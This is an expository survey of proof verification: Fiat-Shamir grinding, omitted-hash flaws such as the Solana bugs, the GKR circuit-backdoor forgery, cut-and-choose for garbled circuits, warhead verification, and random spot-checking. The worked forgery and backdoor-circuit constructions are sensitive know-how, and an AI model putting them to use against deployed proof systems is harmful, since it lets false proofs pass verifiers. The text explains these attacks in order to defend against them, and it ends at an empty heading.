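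No real hash function is a random oracle. A table of a random oracle's outputs for every 256-bit input would have 2^256 rows, while a real hash function is a short program that anyone can read and run. Designers prove their protocol secure with a random oracle, then replace the oracle with a standard hash function and assume that any attack would have to exploit a weakness in that function.

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi showed that this assumption can fail by building schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Barak, and Goldwasser and Kalai, later found similar counterexamples for the Fiat-Shamir transform itself. But these counterexamples used protocols designed to fail, so most cryptographers continued to trust the transform for ordinary protocols.

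### Grinding

Even a perfect random oracle gives the prover an advantage it wouldn't have with a live verifier, because the prover can query the oracle as often as it likes. It can try one commitment after another until the hash gives a favorable challenge, which is called grinding.

Let e be the probability that a false claim passes for one random challenge. An attempt fails with probability 1 − e. With a random oracle, each new commitment gets an independent challenge, so T attempts all fail with probability (1 − e)^T. The prover therefore succeeds with probability

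```
1 − (1 − e)^T
```

This probability is close to T·e when T·e is small, and about 63% when T = 1/e. In the small Schnorr protocol, where e is 1/11, a forger has a 65% chance of success after 11 attempts and a 99% chance after 50.

An attempt usually takes very little computation. Suppose a prover uses Freivalds' check with a hash in place of the live verifier and tries to pass off a matrix with one wrong entry, in the tenth column. The matrix passes if the tenth coordinate of every challenge vector is zero. If the commitment includes a random string to hide the data, the prover can change only that string. Each new string gives a new hash and new vectors, and the prover needs to check only one bit per vector. With a Merkle tree of a million entries, changing one entry's random string means recomputing about 20 hashes. An ordinary computer can make a million such attempts within minutes.

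| Vectors | One live attempt | A million attempts | A trillion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | almost certain | almost certain |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 61.5% | almost certain |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 1.1 million | 59.7% |
| 128 | 1 in 3·10^38 | 1 in 3·10^32 | 1 in 3·10^26 |

A soundness error that is tolerable with a live verifier can therefore be too high with a hash. A customer who checks a supplier's product with ten random vectors catches a false one 99.9% of the time, and the supplier has to explain the failure. If the supplier computes the vectors from a hash, it can try a few thousand false products overnight and send only one that passes, without the customer knowing about the failed attempts.

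The easiest remedy is to make the error smaller. An error e of at most about d/T keeps the chance of success in T attempts below a limit d. Designers often aim for an error near 1/2^128, so that 2^80 attempts succeed with a probability of about 1/2^48. At that error, Freivalds' check on matrices with 10,000 rows uses 128 vectors and about 38 billion multiplications, still far fewer than computing the full product takes.

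Some checks, mainly those of a random sample, would take too much work to reach such a small error. Designers can then make each attempt require more computation, for example by requiring the commitment to include a number that makes its hash start with 20 zero bits. Finding such a number takes about a million hashes. An honest prover has to do this only once, but a cheater has to do it again for every attempt. Alternatively, designers can take the challenge from a live verifier or a public randomness beacon instead of a hash.

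### Protocols with many rounds

If a protocol has several rounds, the prover computes each challenge by hashing everything sent so far. It can then attack one round at a time, trying different messages until the hash gives a favorable challenge. This makes some protocols much weaker than their error with a live verifier would suggest.

Suppose a prover repeats the small Schnorr protocol twenty times in a row to lower the error. Against a live verifier, a cheater has to guess all twenty challenges correctly, with a chance of 1/11^20, or about 1 in 670 billion billion. If a hash function issues the challenges, the cheater can retry the first round until the challenge matches its guess, which takes 11 attempts on average, then keep that round and move on to the second. After about 220 attempts, it has a complete false proof.

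Running the twenty copies in parallel prevents this. The prover sends all twenty first messages together, and one hash determines all twenty challenges. A cheater then has to get all twenty right at once, which takes about 11^20 attempts.

The rounds of the sumcheck protocol can't run in parallel, but in a large field the protocol remains secure because it has round-by-round soundness. At every point in the conversation, the prover is either "doomed" or able to finish honestly, and a doomed prover has a small chance of escaping that state with each new challenge. With a random oracle, a doomed prover who makes T attempts, spread over the rounds in any way, succeeds with probability at most T times that chance. For polynomials of degree 3 and a field of 2^128 elements, the chance is 3/2^128 per challenge, so 2^80 attempts succeed with probability at most about 1 in 94 trillion.

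The field in the example modulo 101 is much too small. The true sum was 5, and the prover claimed 6. One hundred possible first messages fit the false claim and agree with the true polynomial 5X at one point, and each passes if the hash returns that point. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them works, and the prover can try again in the second round.

### Leaving something out of the hash

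Everything the prover has sent to a live verifier is fixed when the challenge arrives, but a hash fixes only the values that went into it. If a programmer leaves a value out of the hash, the prover can choose that value after seeing the challenge.

Suppose the Schnorr challenge is a hash of a alone, without the public key. A forger picks a = 6 without knowing which power of 2 it is, and the hash returns 3. The forger then picks the reply s = 4. The check requires 6·y^3 = 2^4 = 16 modulo 23, and the forger solves this to get y = 4, since 6·4^3 = 384, which is 16 modulo 23. The forger now has a public key and a valid proof of knowing the secret behind it, without having used a secret. In this small group, anyone can see that 4 is 2^2, but in a group large enough for real use the forger would not know the exponent.

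Leaving the statement out of the hash, which cryptographers call "weak" Fiat-Shamir, doesn't help a forger who has to use a key that someone registered earlier. But it is dangerous when the prover supplies the statement along with the proof, as in most modern systems. Khovratovich and colleagues note that it has led to actual attacks. One of the papers they cite is a 2012 analysis of Helios, an online voting system, by Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi.

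The Solana blockchain had two such flaws in 2025. Its ZK ElGamal Proof program checks zero-knowledge proofs about encrypted token balances, for example that a sender has enough money for a transfer. In April, developers learned that the program left several algebraic components of a proof out of the hash. An attacker could have used forged proofs to create tokens or withdraw other people's. Network operators installed a patch within days, and the Solana Foundation reported no known theft. In June, a researcher found that the program's hash also omitted a value the prover chose in a proof about transfer fees. The operators then switched the program off.

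In both cases, the hash function and the protocol on paper worked as intended. The omission is hard to find by testing because honest proofs still pass.

### Proving a false statement with the right hash

The attack by Khovratovich and colleagues works even when the hash covers everything, the field is large and the hash function has no known weakness. It needs no grinding because the false proof always passes.

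The target is a widely used argument that combines GKR, the layer-by-layer protocol for checking a circuit, with a polynomial commitment. The prover claims that a circuit C gives the output y for a public input x and some secret input w, called the witness. The protocol has five steps:

1. The parties agree on the circuit, and the verifier keeps a short digest of it, such as a hash.
2. The prover sends x and y and commits to w.
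3. The verifier picks a random point r and computes the value at r of the polynomial that extends the output y.
4. The parties use GKR to reduce the claim about this value to claims about x and w.
5. The verifier checks the claim about x itself and uses the commitment to check the claim about w.

With a live verifier, this is sound as long as the commitment is binding. After the Fiat-Shamir transform, r is the hash of the circuit's digest, x, y and the commitment to w.

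The attacker builds a circuit that computes this hash. The circuit has no public input, and the false claim is that some witness makes it output (0, 0). It does the following:

1. It reads its witness as the digest of a circuit.
2. It computes the commitment to this witness.
3. It hashes the digest, the claimed output (0, 0) and the commitment, which gives a number γ.
4. It outputs γ and γ − 1.

The two outputs always differ by one, so they cannot both be zero, and the claim is false for every witness. The prover uses the circuit's own digest as the witness. The circuit then hashes the same values as the verifier does in the third step of the protocol, so γ equals r.

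Suppose the hash returns 37, again modulo 101. The circuit really outputs 37 and 36, and the line through these two values is 37 − X. The claimed output (0, 0) gives a line that is zero everywhere. The two lines meet only at X = 37, which is where the verifier compares them. From then on, the prover is defending a true claim and can follow the protocol honestly. A live verifier would have picked 37 with probability 1/101, and in a field of 2^128 elements it would almost never pick the point where the lines meet.

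The attacker can supply the circuit's digest as a witness after the circuit is finished. Writing the digest into the circuit itself would change the circuit, and therefore the digest.

The attack doesn't contradict the proof in the random-oracle model. The attack needs a circuit that contains the hash function, and a circuit can't contain a random oracle, because a random oracle has no short description.

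### Backdoors in ordinary circuits

A second version of the attack works even if the verifier refuses circuits that output something as odd as a hash and its predecessor. For almost any circuit C, input x* and desired output y*, the attacker can build a circuit C* that computes the same function as C, and then prove that C* outputs y* on x*, whether or not it does. C's witness only has to be long enough to hold the digest.

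C* first computes the real output y. It also computes a number γ and passes γ, γ − 1, y and y* to a final selector. If the selector's first two inputs are a and b, its output is

```
(a − b)·(y − y*) + y*
```

Since γ and γ − 1 always differ by one, the selector always outputs y, and C* behaves like C on every input. But the cheating prover runs the selector's part of GKR as if the first two inputs were both zero. The selector would then output y*, so the prover can claim the false output and still follow the protocol honestly through this layer.

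After that layer, the prover has to defend a value of the polynomial for the false list (0, 0, y, y*) at a random point. The true list is (γ, γ − 1, y, y*). The polynomials for the two lists have the same value whenever the first coordinate of the point equals γ. C* ensures this by simulating the protocol, including the hash, and setting γ to the coordinate that the hash will produce. The prover's claim is therefore also true for the true list, so the prover can finish the proof honestly.

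Testing C* on any number of inputs won't reveal the backdoor, since all its outputs are correct. A verifier would have to inspect how the circuit computes them, and an attacker can make this hard by obfuscating the circuit.

Both versions are efficient, but the attacker has to choose the circuit after learning the hash function and the commitment scheme. Khovratovich and colleagues also describe versions for circuits fixed in advance. One uses a circuit that can run any program, and the attacker's witness is a program that reproduces its own code. This works for any hash function and commitment scheme, but it is impractical because the circuit has to be extremely deep. Another uses a circuit that evaluates other circuits. It is more efficient but needs a commitment scheme in which adding two commitments gives a commitment to the combined data. The researchers couldn't apply it directly to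 schemes based on Merkle trees, but it does work if the prover commits to separate parts of the witness with separate Merkle roots, as many newer systems do.

### Does the attack matter in practice?

The security writer Bruce Schneier doesn't expect the attack to lead to practical cryptanalysis. In his Schneier on Security post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), he calls the result exciting in theory but the situations it covers "still highly contrived". Khovratovich and colleagues, however, call the proof system they attacked "standard, natural and practical".

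These judgments are compatible because the attack works on an ordinary protocol but requires a circuit that nobody would write by accident. Circuits that compute the hash and the commitment are common, though, because some systems prove that they have checked an earlier proof, and for this the circuit must contain the verifier's hash. The researchers also informed Polyhedra, a company whose deployed Expander system uses this kind of argument, and Polyhedra changed its code to defend against the attack.

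The risk depends mostly on who chooses the circuit. This attack poses little risk to a verifier who writes a simple circuit itself. The paper excludes some very simple circuits, such as those that multiply a long list of numbers, because they have a standard form with no room for a backdoor. A verifier who accepts any program from the prover, identified only by a digest, is exposed. Schneier's assessment therefore seems right for signatures and small fixed circuits, but too relaxed for services that prove arbitrary programs written by strangers.

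The suggested repairs aim to keep the hash out of the circuit. A system can limit the circuit's layers and use a hash function that needs more layers than the limit, applying the function several times if necessary. It can also have the prover commit to some of the circuit's intermediate values, so that each part GKR handles is too shallow to contain the hash. These commitments give up some of GKR's advantage, which is that it works without them. Nobody has published a proof that these repairs are sufficient, and Khovratovich and colleagues describe their security as an open question.

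Researchers have also built special hash functions that make the transform provably secure under standard assumptions, without a random oracle. So far, these proofs mostly cover deterministic computations, in which the prover has no secret witness. Claims about confidential model weights fall outside that class.

A live verifier avoids the problem entirely. The attacker must finish the circuit before the verifier draws r, so the circuit can't compute it.

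### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, and the White House repeated this the next day, according to CNA.

The agencies didn't name the affected systems. Two days before the announcement, Anthropic had published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. One describes a better quantum attack on these standards, and the other three support their security, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). But a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic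 Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected. The National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators to look for systems that use these curves, while still accepting larger curves and RSA, an older public-key method, as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, finds this conclusion less convincing because the NSA had already recommended the same larger curves and RSA keys in earlier guidance.

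The public statements don't establish whether the discoveries affect hash functions. The NSA's list of systems to look for includes only public-key methods, and its advisory still recommends the hash functions SHA-384 and SHA-512, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*. This is weak evidence that these functions are safe, since the recommendation comes from a standard list of approved algorithms.

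If Valsorda is right, Schnorr's protocol would fail on the affected curves even with a perfect hash function. An attacker could compute the secret x from the public key and answer every challenge correctly. Some polynomial commitments also rely on elliptic curves, and a prover who can compute discrete logarithms could open many of them to false values after seeing the challenge. Merkle roots don't depend on elliptic curves, so they would remain binding.

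## How does cut-and-choose work?

In cut-and-choose, the prover prepares many copies of an object, the verifier opens a random selection, and the parties use the unopened ones. The name comes from how two children share a cake, with one cutting it and the other choosing a piece. The method is for objects that the verifier can't inspect without spoiling them, so the evidence has to come from other copies. Freivalds' check, by contrast, tests the same matrix that the customer will use.

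Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob checks that the two totals match.

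Suppose the bags really hold 30 and 31 marbles. Alice can hide the difference with a rigged pair of buckets that hold 501 and 500, because both totals are then 531. This works only if Bob leaves that pair closed, which happens with probability 1/10. If she rigs two pairs, Bob always finds at least one. As in Freivalds' check, Bob can announce his choice openly once Alice has committed, which she does here by filling the buckets. They can't use a pair that Bob has opened, because he could subtract his counts from the totals and learn what the bags hold.

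### Garbled circuits

Garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1986, let two parties compute a result from private inputs without showing each other those inputs. For example, one party may hold a secret encryption key and the other a message to encrypt with it. They first write the computation as a circuit of simple gates such as AND and OR. The constructor, who is the prover here, picks two random keys for every wire, one that stands for 0 and one that stands for 1. For an AND gate with input wires a and b and output wire c, it encrypts four entries:

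```
a0 and b0 unlock c0      a0 and b1 unlock c0
a1 and b0 unlock c0      a1 and b1 unlock c1
```

The constructor shuffles the entries and sends them to the evaluator, who is the verifier. The evaluator gets only one key for each input wire, so it can decrypt only one entry per gate. If it has keys a1 and b0, it decrypts c0 but can't tell that c0 stands for 0. It works through the circuit this way, then uses a table that translates only the final keys into bits.

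The constructor can send the keys for its own input directly, since they look random. For the evaluator's input, the parties use oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the constructor offers both keys for a wire and the evaluator receives the one it wants without the constructor learning which.

A dishonest constructor could put c1 into three of the four entries, which turns the AND gate into an OR gate. The evaluator wouldn't notice, because it decrypts one entry and sees a random key either way. Lindell and Pinkas (2011), in *Secure Two-Party Computation via Cut-and-Choose Oblivious Transfer*, prevent this with the following steps:

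1. The constructor garbles the same circuit s times, with new random keys each time.
2. The evaluator secretly selects half of the circuits to open. Through a special oblivious transfer, it receives both keys for each of its input wires in the selected circuits, and one key per wire in the others.
3. The constructor sends all s circuits, together with values that commit it to the keys for its own input.
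4. The evaluator announces its selection. To prove that it hasn't changed the selection, it shows pairs of keys that it could have only for the selected circuits.
5. The constructor reveals the remaining input keys of the selected circuits. The evaluator decrypts every gate and compares the result with the agreed circuit.
6. The constructor sends the keys for its own input in the closed circuits and proves that they stand for the same input in each. The evaluator runs these circuits.

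In Freivalds' check, the verifier can draw r after the commitment, but here the evaluator makes its selection before the circuits arrive, and the oblivious transfer keeps that selection hidden until step 4. This order prevents another attack, which was possible in an earlier protocol where the evaluator received its own input keys separately from the keys for checking. A constructor could send a useless key for the value 0 of the evaluator's first input bit and still pass every check. An evaluator whose first bit was 0 could then run none of the circuits, and its failure revealed the bit.

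Opening a circuit reveals how the constructor built it but nothing about anyone's input, because the constructor hasn't yet sent the keys for its input. The evaluator must discard an opened circuit because it now knows which key stands for 0 and which for 1 on every wire. If the constructor sent its input keys for that circuit, the evaluator could read the input.

### When the closed circuits disagree

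Even if all the opened circuits are correct, a few of the closed ones may be wrong. The evaluator may then get different results from different circuits, which proves that the constructor cheated. But if the evaluator stops when this happens, it can reveal its own input. Suppose the constructor makes one circuit that works properly if the evaluator's first input bit is 1 and produces garbage if it is 0. Half the time, this circuit stays closed, and the constructor can learn the bit by seeing whether the evaluator stops.

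In early protocols, the evaluator therefore carried on and accepted the result that most of the closed circuits gave. Lindell (2015), in *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries*, calls this an "absurd situation", because the evaluator knows about the cheating and can't do anything about it. The majority rule also requires many circuits, because a constructor needs to corrupt only about a quarter of them, which is half of those that stay closed. With 128 circuits, of which the evaluator opens exactly 64, the constructor needs 32 wrong circuits to stay closed. The chance of this is about 1/2^40. It is lower than the 1/2^32 that would apply if each circuit stayed closed independently with probability 1/2, because each wrong circuit that stays closed makes it more likely that the evaluator opens the others.

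Lindell's 2013 protocol replaces the majority rule with a second, much smaller computation. All the circuits use the same two keys for each output wire. If two circuits disagree, the evaluator holds both keys for at least one output wire, which an honest constructor's circuits would never give it. It enters these keys into the second computation and receives the constructor's input, which it combines with its own to compute the correct result. If the circuits agree, the evaluator enters random values and receives nothing. The constructor can't tell which happened, so it learns nothing about the evaluator's input.

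The constructor must wait until this second computation ends before opening the selected circuits. An opened circuit reveals both keys for every output wire, and a dishonest evaluator could use them to obtain an honest constructor's input.

### Counting the cases for four circuits

Suppose first that the evaluator opens exactly two of the four circuits, A, B, C and D. There are six possible selections: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD.

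| Wrong circuits | Selections that miss them | What the evaluator then runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | BC, BD, CD | One wrong and one correct circuit |
| A and B | CD | Two wrong circuits |
| A, B and C | None | |

With one wrong circuit, the constructor escapes detection in three of six cases. The results are then tied, so a majority rule can't settle which is right. If a tie counts as a success for the constructor, the error is 1/2. Lindell's second computation resolves the tie, so the constructor has to corrupt two circuits and succeeds only if the selection is CD, which reduces the error to 1/6.

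Lindell lowers the error further by having the evaluator flip a separate coin for each circuit. Four coins give 16 selections, and the protocol excludes the one that opens all four, which leaves 15. Suppose only A is wrong. In seven cases the evaluator opens A and catches the constructor. In another seven it runs A together with at least one correct circuit and still gets the right result. The constructor succeeds only if the evaluator opens exactly B, C and D, so the error is 1/15. The error is the same for any other set of wrong circuits, because only one selection opens all the correct circuits and none of the wrong ones.

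For larger numbers of circuits, leaving out one selection barely changes the error, which is about 1/2^s. The table shows how many circuits each method needs for an error of 2^(-40), or about one in a trillion.

| Method | Error with s circuits | Circuits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lindell and Pinkas's 2007 protocol | 2^(-s/17) | 680 |
| Lindell and Pinkas's 2011 protocol | 2^(-0.311s) | 128 |
| Majority rule with 60% of circuits opened | 2^(-0.32s) | 125 |
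| Lindell's method with exactly half opened | 1 divided by the number of ways to choose half | 44 |
| Lindell's method with separate coins | 2^(-s) | 40 |

The second computation uses about 120 more circuits, but they are tiny. For AES, a standard encryption method, Lindell calculates that the parties exchange about 178 million bits instead of 450 million. However, they have to perform more public-key operations, which are computationally intensive. He estimates that the new protocol is faster for any circuit with 128-bit inputs and more than 192 gates.

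The error probabilities in the table assume that a live evaluator selects which circuits to check. If the constructor instead derived the selection from a hash of its circuits, it could keep generating new circuits until the hash produced a favorable selection.

### Cheaters who fear being caught

An error of one in a trillion protects the evaluator even from a constructor who doesn't mind being caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009) argues that companies and governments often do mind, because discovered fraud damages their reputation. It defines a covert adversary as someone willing to cheat but unwilling to be caught. A protocol for covert adversaries has a deterrence factor ε, which means it detects an attempt to cheat with probability at least ε.

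In their protocol, the constructor makes n circuits and the evaluator opens all but one. To guard against useless keys in the oblivious transfer, the parties also split each input bit into m random parts. The deterrence factor is (1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/2^(m−1)). It is 1/2 with three circuits and three parts, and about 0.9 with ten of each.

Whether that is enough depends on what the cheater can win and lose. Let G be the gain from successful cheating and L the loss from being caught. The expected gain is

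```
(1 − ε)·G − ε·L
```

Suppose a company would gain G = $10 million by cheating if it isn't caught and lose L = $4 million if it is. If the deterrence factor ε, the probability of being caught, is 1/2, the company can expect to gain 5 − 2 = $3 million, so it will cheat. With ε = 0.9, it can expect to lose 3.6 − 1 = $2.6 million. The break-even point is ε = G/(G + L), or about 0.71. Five circuits and five parts would be enough to deter the company, since they give a deterrence factor of 0.75.

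The calculation assumes that a cheater who gets caught gains nothing. If the company kept the $10 million anyway, it would come out $6 million ahead even if it was certain to be caught. Aumann and Lindell therefore offer a strict version of their definition, in which a cheater who is caught learns nothing about the other party's input. The calculation also assumes that a cheater who gets caught is penalized. If the company loses nothing when caught and can try again, then with a deterrence factor of 0.9 it succeeds after ten attempts on average.

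Lindell's method reaches a deterrence factor of 0.99 with eight main circuits, compared with 24 for Lindell and Pinkas's 2011 protocol and 100 for Aumann and Lindell's. If one of the eight circuits is wrong, the evaluator opens it only half the time, so a factor of 0.99 doesn't mean that the evaluator catches 99% of constructors who corrupt a circuit. But the constructor succeeds only about once in 256 attempts, and otherwise the evaluator quietly computes the right result. With the amounts above, the company would still lose almost $2 million per attempt on average.

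In the basic version of covert security, the evaluator can't prove to anyone else that it caught a cheater. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that the evaluator can publish without revealing its input, and that nobody can forge to frame an honest party. A cheater who is caught then faces worse consequences, so a smaller deterrence factor can be enough.

### Comparing nuclear warheads

A similar method could help verify nuclear disarmament. A country dismantling warheads (the host) wants to show an inspector that they are genuine without revealing their design. Electronic systems can measure a warhead and display only "yes" or "no", but the host could tamper with them and the inspector could use them to spy. In the 2014 *Nature* paper *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a comparison that never records the sensitive measurement.

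The host shines neutrons through a warhead onto an array of detectors. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used detectors filled with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Before the inspection, the host preloads each detector with as many bubbles as a genuine warhead would prevent from forming. Suppose a detector would show 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the way and 500 behind a genuine warhead. The host preloads it with 700, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,200. Every detector then shows the same total, apart from random noise, and the inspector could have predicted this without seeing the warhead. If a fake produces 600 bubbles instead of 500, the total is 1,300, which is nearly three standard deviations too high.

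The host could prepare a preload that matches a fake. To prevent this, the inspection also includes a reference warhead that the inspector believes to be genuine. The host preloads one set of detectors for each item while the inspector is absent. The inspector then chooses the angle and the neutron energy, and randomly assigns the sets to the items. These choices can be public because the host has already loaded the detectors, provided it can't tamper with them afterward.

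With one reference warhead and one fake, the host's best plan is to prepare one correct preload and one that matches the fake. Half the time, the inspector pairs them the way the host hopes. Otherwise, both totals come out wrong. Glaser (2015), in a talk at Los Alamos, gave the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. With perfect measurements, the probability of detecting the fake within five rounds would be 1 − (1/2)^5, or 96.9%.

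Real measurements are noisy, so a mismatch may go unnoticed with some probability β. For n items, including the reference, Philippe and colleagues show that the host escapes detection with probability at most

```
1/n + β·(1 − 1/n)
```

With ten items and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.19, so one round catches a cheating host at least 81% of the time. The host reaches the bound by presenting one fake or nine. With five fakes, there are 252 ways to distribute the matching preloads, and only one works. The bound applies at an angle and energy where the fake differs clearly from a real warhead, so the inspector may have to try several angles and energies.

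The marble example is plain cut-and-choose, because Bob opens nine of ten pairs. The inspector can't open a preload, because it is a negative image of the warhead and would reveal its shape. Opening it is unnecessary, because assigning a preload made for a fake to the reference warhead will expose it. The parties use plain cut-and-choose for the empty detectors. The host makes more detectors than the inspection needs, and the inspector selects which ones to use and can take the rest home to check their calibration.

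Philippe and colleagues tested the system on blocks of aluminum and steel instead of warheads, using a single angle and energy. The system correctly matched an identical object to the reference and could detect significant differences in other objects. These results support the measuring technique, but they provide little evidence of how well the system would detect a carefully designed fake warhead.

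The protocol also shows only that the items match. If the reference is a fake, nine identical fakes will pass every round. The inspector therefore needs some other reason to trust the reference, and Philippe and colleagues suggest letting the inspector pick it from a deployed missile or other delivery system. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a newer method that hides the measurement behind a mask of unknown composition, but it still needs a trusted "golden copy" to compare each warhead with.

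### Why a single training run doesn't fit

Cut-and-choose needs interchangeable copies. The constructor in Lindell and Pinkas's protocol can garble the same circuit 128 times and use any copy in place of any other. A developer making a claim about how it trained a model has usually done only one full training run. To use cut-and-choose, it would have to train several models the same way, open all but one of the runs and deploy the remaining model. Even two runs would double the cost, and an auditor who opened one of them would miss a single dishonest run half the time.

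Opening a training run would also reveal more than opening a garbled circuit does. The evaluator opens a circuit before the constructor enters its private input, but every training run already contains the data the developer may want to keep confidential.

An auditor could instead check random parts of the one run, but each part does different work and depends on the parts before it. In Lindell's protocol, the evaluator gets the right result if at least one closed circuit is correct, whereas in a training run, a single dishonest part that the auditor doesn't check can make the developer's claim false.

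## How many random checks are enough?

The number of random checks a verifier needs depends on the share of results that are false, not on how many results there are. If 10% of a billion results are false, 29 checks will find at least one false result more than 95% of the time. If only one of the billion is false, 29 checks will almost certainly miss it.

Projects such as SETI@home made this a practical question. Until 2020, SETI@home split a search for radio signals from other civilizations among volunteers' home computers, and The New York Times reported that some apparent signals came from people who had falsified their results. Rerunning everything would save no work, and Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008) note in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* that verifying the output of many tasks takes as much work as computing it.

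### Ringers

Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, proposed hiding inputs with known answers among the tasks. They called these inputs ringers.

Suppose the verifier wants to find the password behind a hash value and gives a prover a million candidates to try. The verifier first picks ten of the candidates at random, hashes them and puts the ten hashes on a list of targets with the real one. The prover has to report every candidate whose hash is on the list. It can't tell the planted targets from the real one, so it has to try every candidate to be sure of finding all ten. If it tries only 90% of them, the probability that it finds all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

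A prover that knows there are ten ringers can stop after finding the last one, which saves about 9% of the work on average. The verifier can prevent this by adding targets that no candidate matches, so the prover never knows whether it has found every match.

The verifier has to keep the ringers secret until the prover has finished and choose new ones for every batch, because a prover who knows them can report them without searching. The method suits searches like this one, where a target doesn't reveal the input that produces it.

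### Sampling after a commitment

In 2004, Wenliang Du and colleagues published a method that hides nothing from the prover. The verifier doesn't decide what to check until the prover has committed to all its results:

1. The verifier gives the prover N inputs and a function f.
2. The prover computes f for every input, builds a Merkle tree with the results as entries, and sends the root.
3. The verifier draws k positions at random and announces them.
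4. The prover sends the results at these positions, with the hashes that connect them to the root.
5. The verifier recomputes f for the k inputs, compares the results and checks the hashes.

Without the root, the prover could wait for the positions and compute only those k results. Sending the full list would also prevent this, but it would require more communication. A list of ten billion two-byte scores takes up 20 gigabytes, while opening 1,000 of them requires 34 hashes each, or about 1.1 megabytes in total.

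The prover can skip a result and put a random string where its hash should be, and the verifier will notice only if the sample includes that entry. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for checking commercial language-model services, describes a related problem. A hash value has so many possible inputs that a consistent trace with that hash trivially exists, even if nobody has computed one. The verifier's evidence about the entries it doesn't open therefore comes entirely from the random sample.

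Sampling also works poorly if the answers are easy to guess. Suppose the prover must report whether each stretch of radio noise contains a signal, and one in a million does. A lazy prover can commit to "no" everywhere without looking, and 1,000 random checks will find no error 99.9% of the time. Ringers would expose this prover, since it would miss the planted signals. With sampling, the verifier should ask for commitments to values that are hard to guess, such as the measured strength of each frequency. In general, if a prover skips a share u of the tasks and each guess is right with probability q, the share of false entries is u(1 − q).

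### From the sample to a probability

Let s be the share of false entries. A random sample lands on a correct entry with probability 1 − s. If the verifier draws the k positions independently, the probabilities multiply, and the prover passes with probability

```
(1 − s)^k
```

With s = 0.1, ten samples leave the prover a 35% chance of passing, and 29 samples leave it 4.7%.

If the verifier never draws the same position twice, every correct entry it draws leaves fewer correct ones behind. With F false entries among N, the exact probability of passing is

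```
(N−F)/N · (N−F−1)/(N−1) · ... · (N−F−k+1)/(N−k+1)
```

With ten false entries among 100 and ten samples, this gives 33.0% instead of 34.9%. In a list of a million entries, the two formulas give nearly the same result.

| False share | Samples for a 5% chance of passing | Samples for a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 20 |
| 10% | 29 | 132 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |
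| One in a million | about 3 million | about 13.8 million |

If a small share s of the entries is false, the verifier needs about 3/s random samples to catch the prover 95% of the time. After 29 correct samples, the verifier has good evidence that fewer than 10% of the entries are false, but a prover with 2% false entries would still pass 56% of the time.

Much smaller samples can deter a prover who cheats only to save work. Suppose a job pays $100 and costs the prover $60 in computing, and the verifier checks one random entry and refuses to pay if it is false. A prover who skips a tenth of the job saves $6 but loses $10 in payment on average. Both amounts grow in proportion to the work skipped, so one check is enough as long as the job is profitable and the prover can't guess the results. Golle and Mironov's weaker scheme also relies on discouraging cheating. The verifier needs a stronger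 check if the prover profits from the false result itself, since losing the $100 may not matter to that prover.

### One false step

If exactly one of N entries is false, checking k different entries at random finds it with probability k/N. In a list of a million entries, checking 1,000 gives a 0.1% chance of finding the false one, and a 95% chance requires checking 950,000.

This matters most when each step of a computation uses the result of the previous one. A prover can falsify one step and carry out all the later ones honestly. The final result is then wrong, but only one step would fail a check.

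The commitment also has to fix the connections between the steps. If the tree had separate entries for the output of one step and the input of the next, the prover could make the two differ, and each step would still pass when checked alone. *FlashProve-Next* prevents this by storing each value once, so the step that produces the value and every step that uses it refer to the same entry.

Freivalds' check catches a single wrong number in a matrix half the time because multiplying by a random column combines all the numbers in each row. Sampling checks entries one at a time, so it lacks this advantage.

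### Drawing the sample from a hash

Du and colleagues also described a version without a live verifier. The prover applies a hash function g to the root to get the first position, applies g again to get the second, and so on. It then sends the root and the openings in a single message.

If a prover can compute the challenges itself, it can keep trying new commitments until the samples miss every false entry, which is called grinding. With 10% false entries and ten samples, this takes about three attempts on average. To reduce the chance of success to 1/2^128 per attempt, the verifier would need 843 samples, or 8,828 if only 1% of the entries are false.

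To avoid such large samples, Du and colleagues made g slow, for example by applying an ordinary hash function many times, so that grinding would take at least as much computation as the whole job. A cheater needs 1/(1 − s)^k attempts on average, so k evaluations of g should together take a fraction (1 − s)^k of the job's computation. An honest prover does this extra work once, and the verifier repeats it when recomputing the positions. With s = 0.1, the fraction is 35% for ten samples, about 1% for 44 and less than a millionth for 132.

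A cheater can abandon an attempt as soon as one position hits a false entry, which takes about ten evaluations of g on average, not the k that this calculation assumes. With 132 samples, grinding then takes only about 8% of the job's work, less than the 10% the cheater saves. Designers should therefore make g somewhat slower than the rule suggests. A slow hash also does little to stop a prover who is willing to do twice the job's work to get a false result accepted.

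### Making a single error spread

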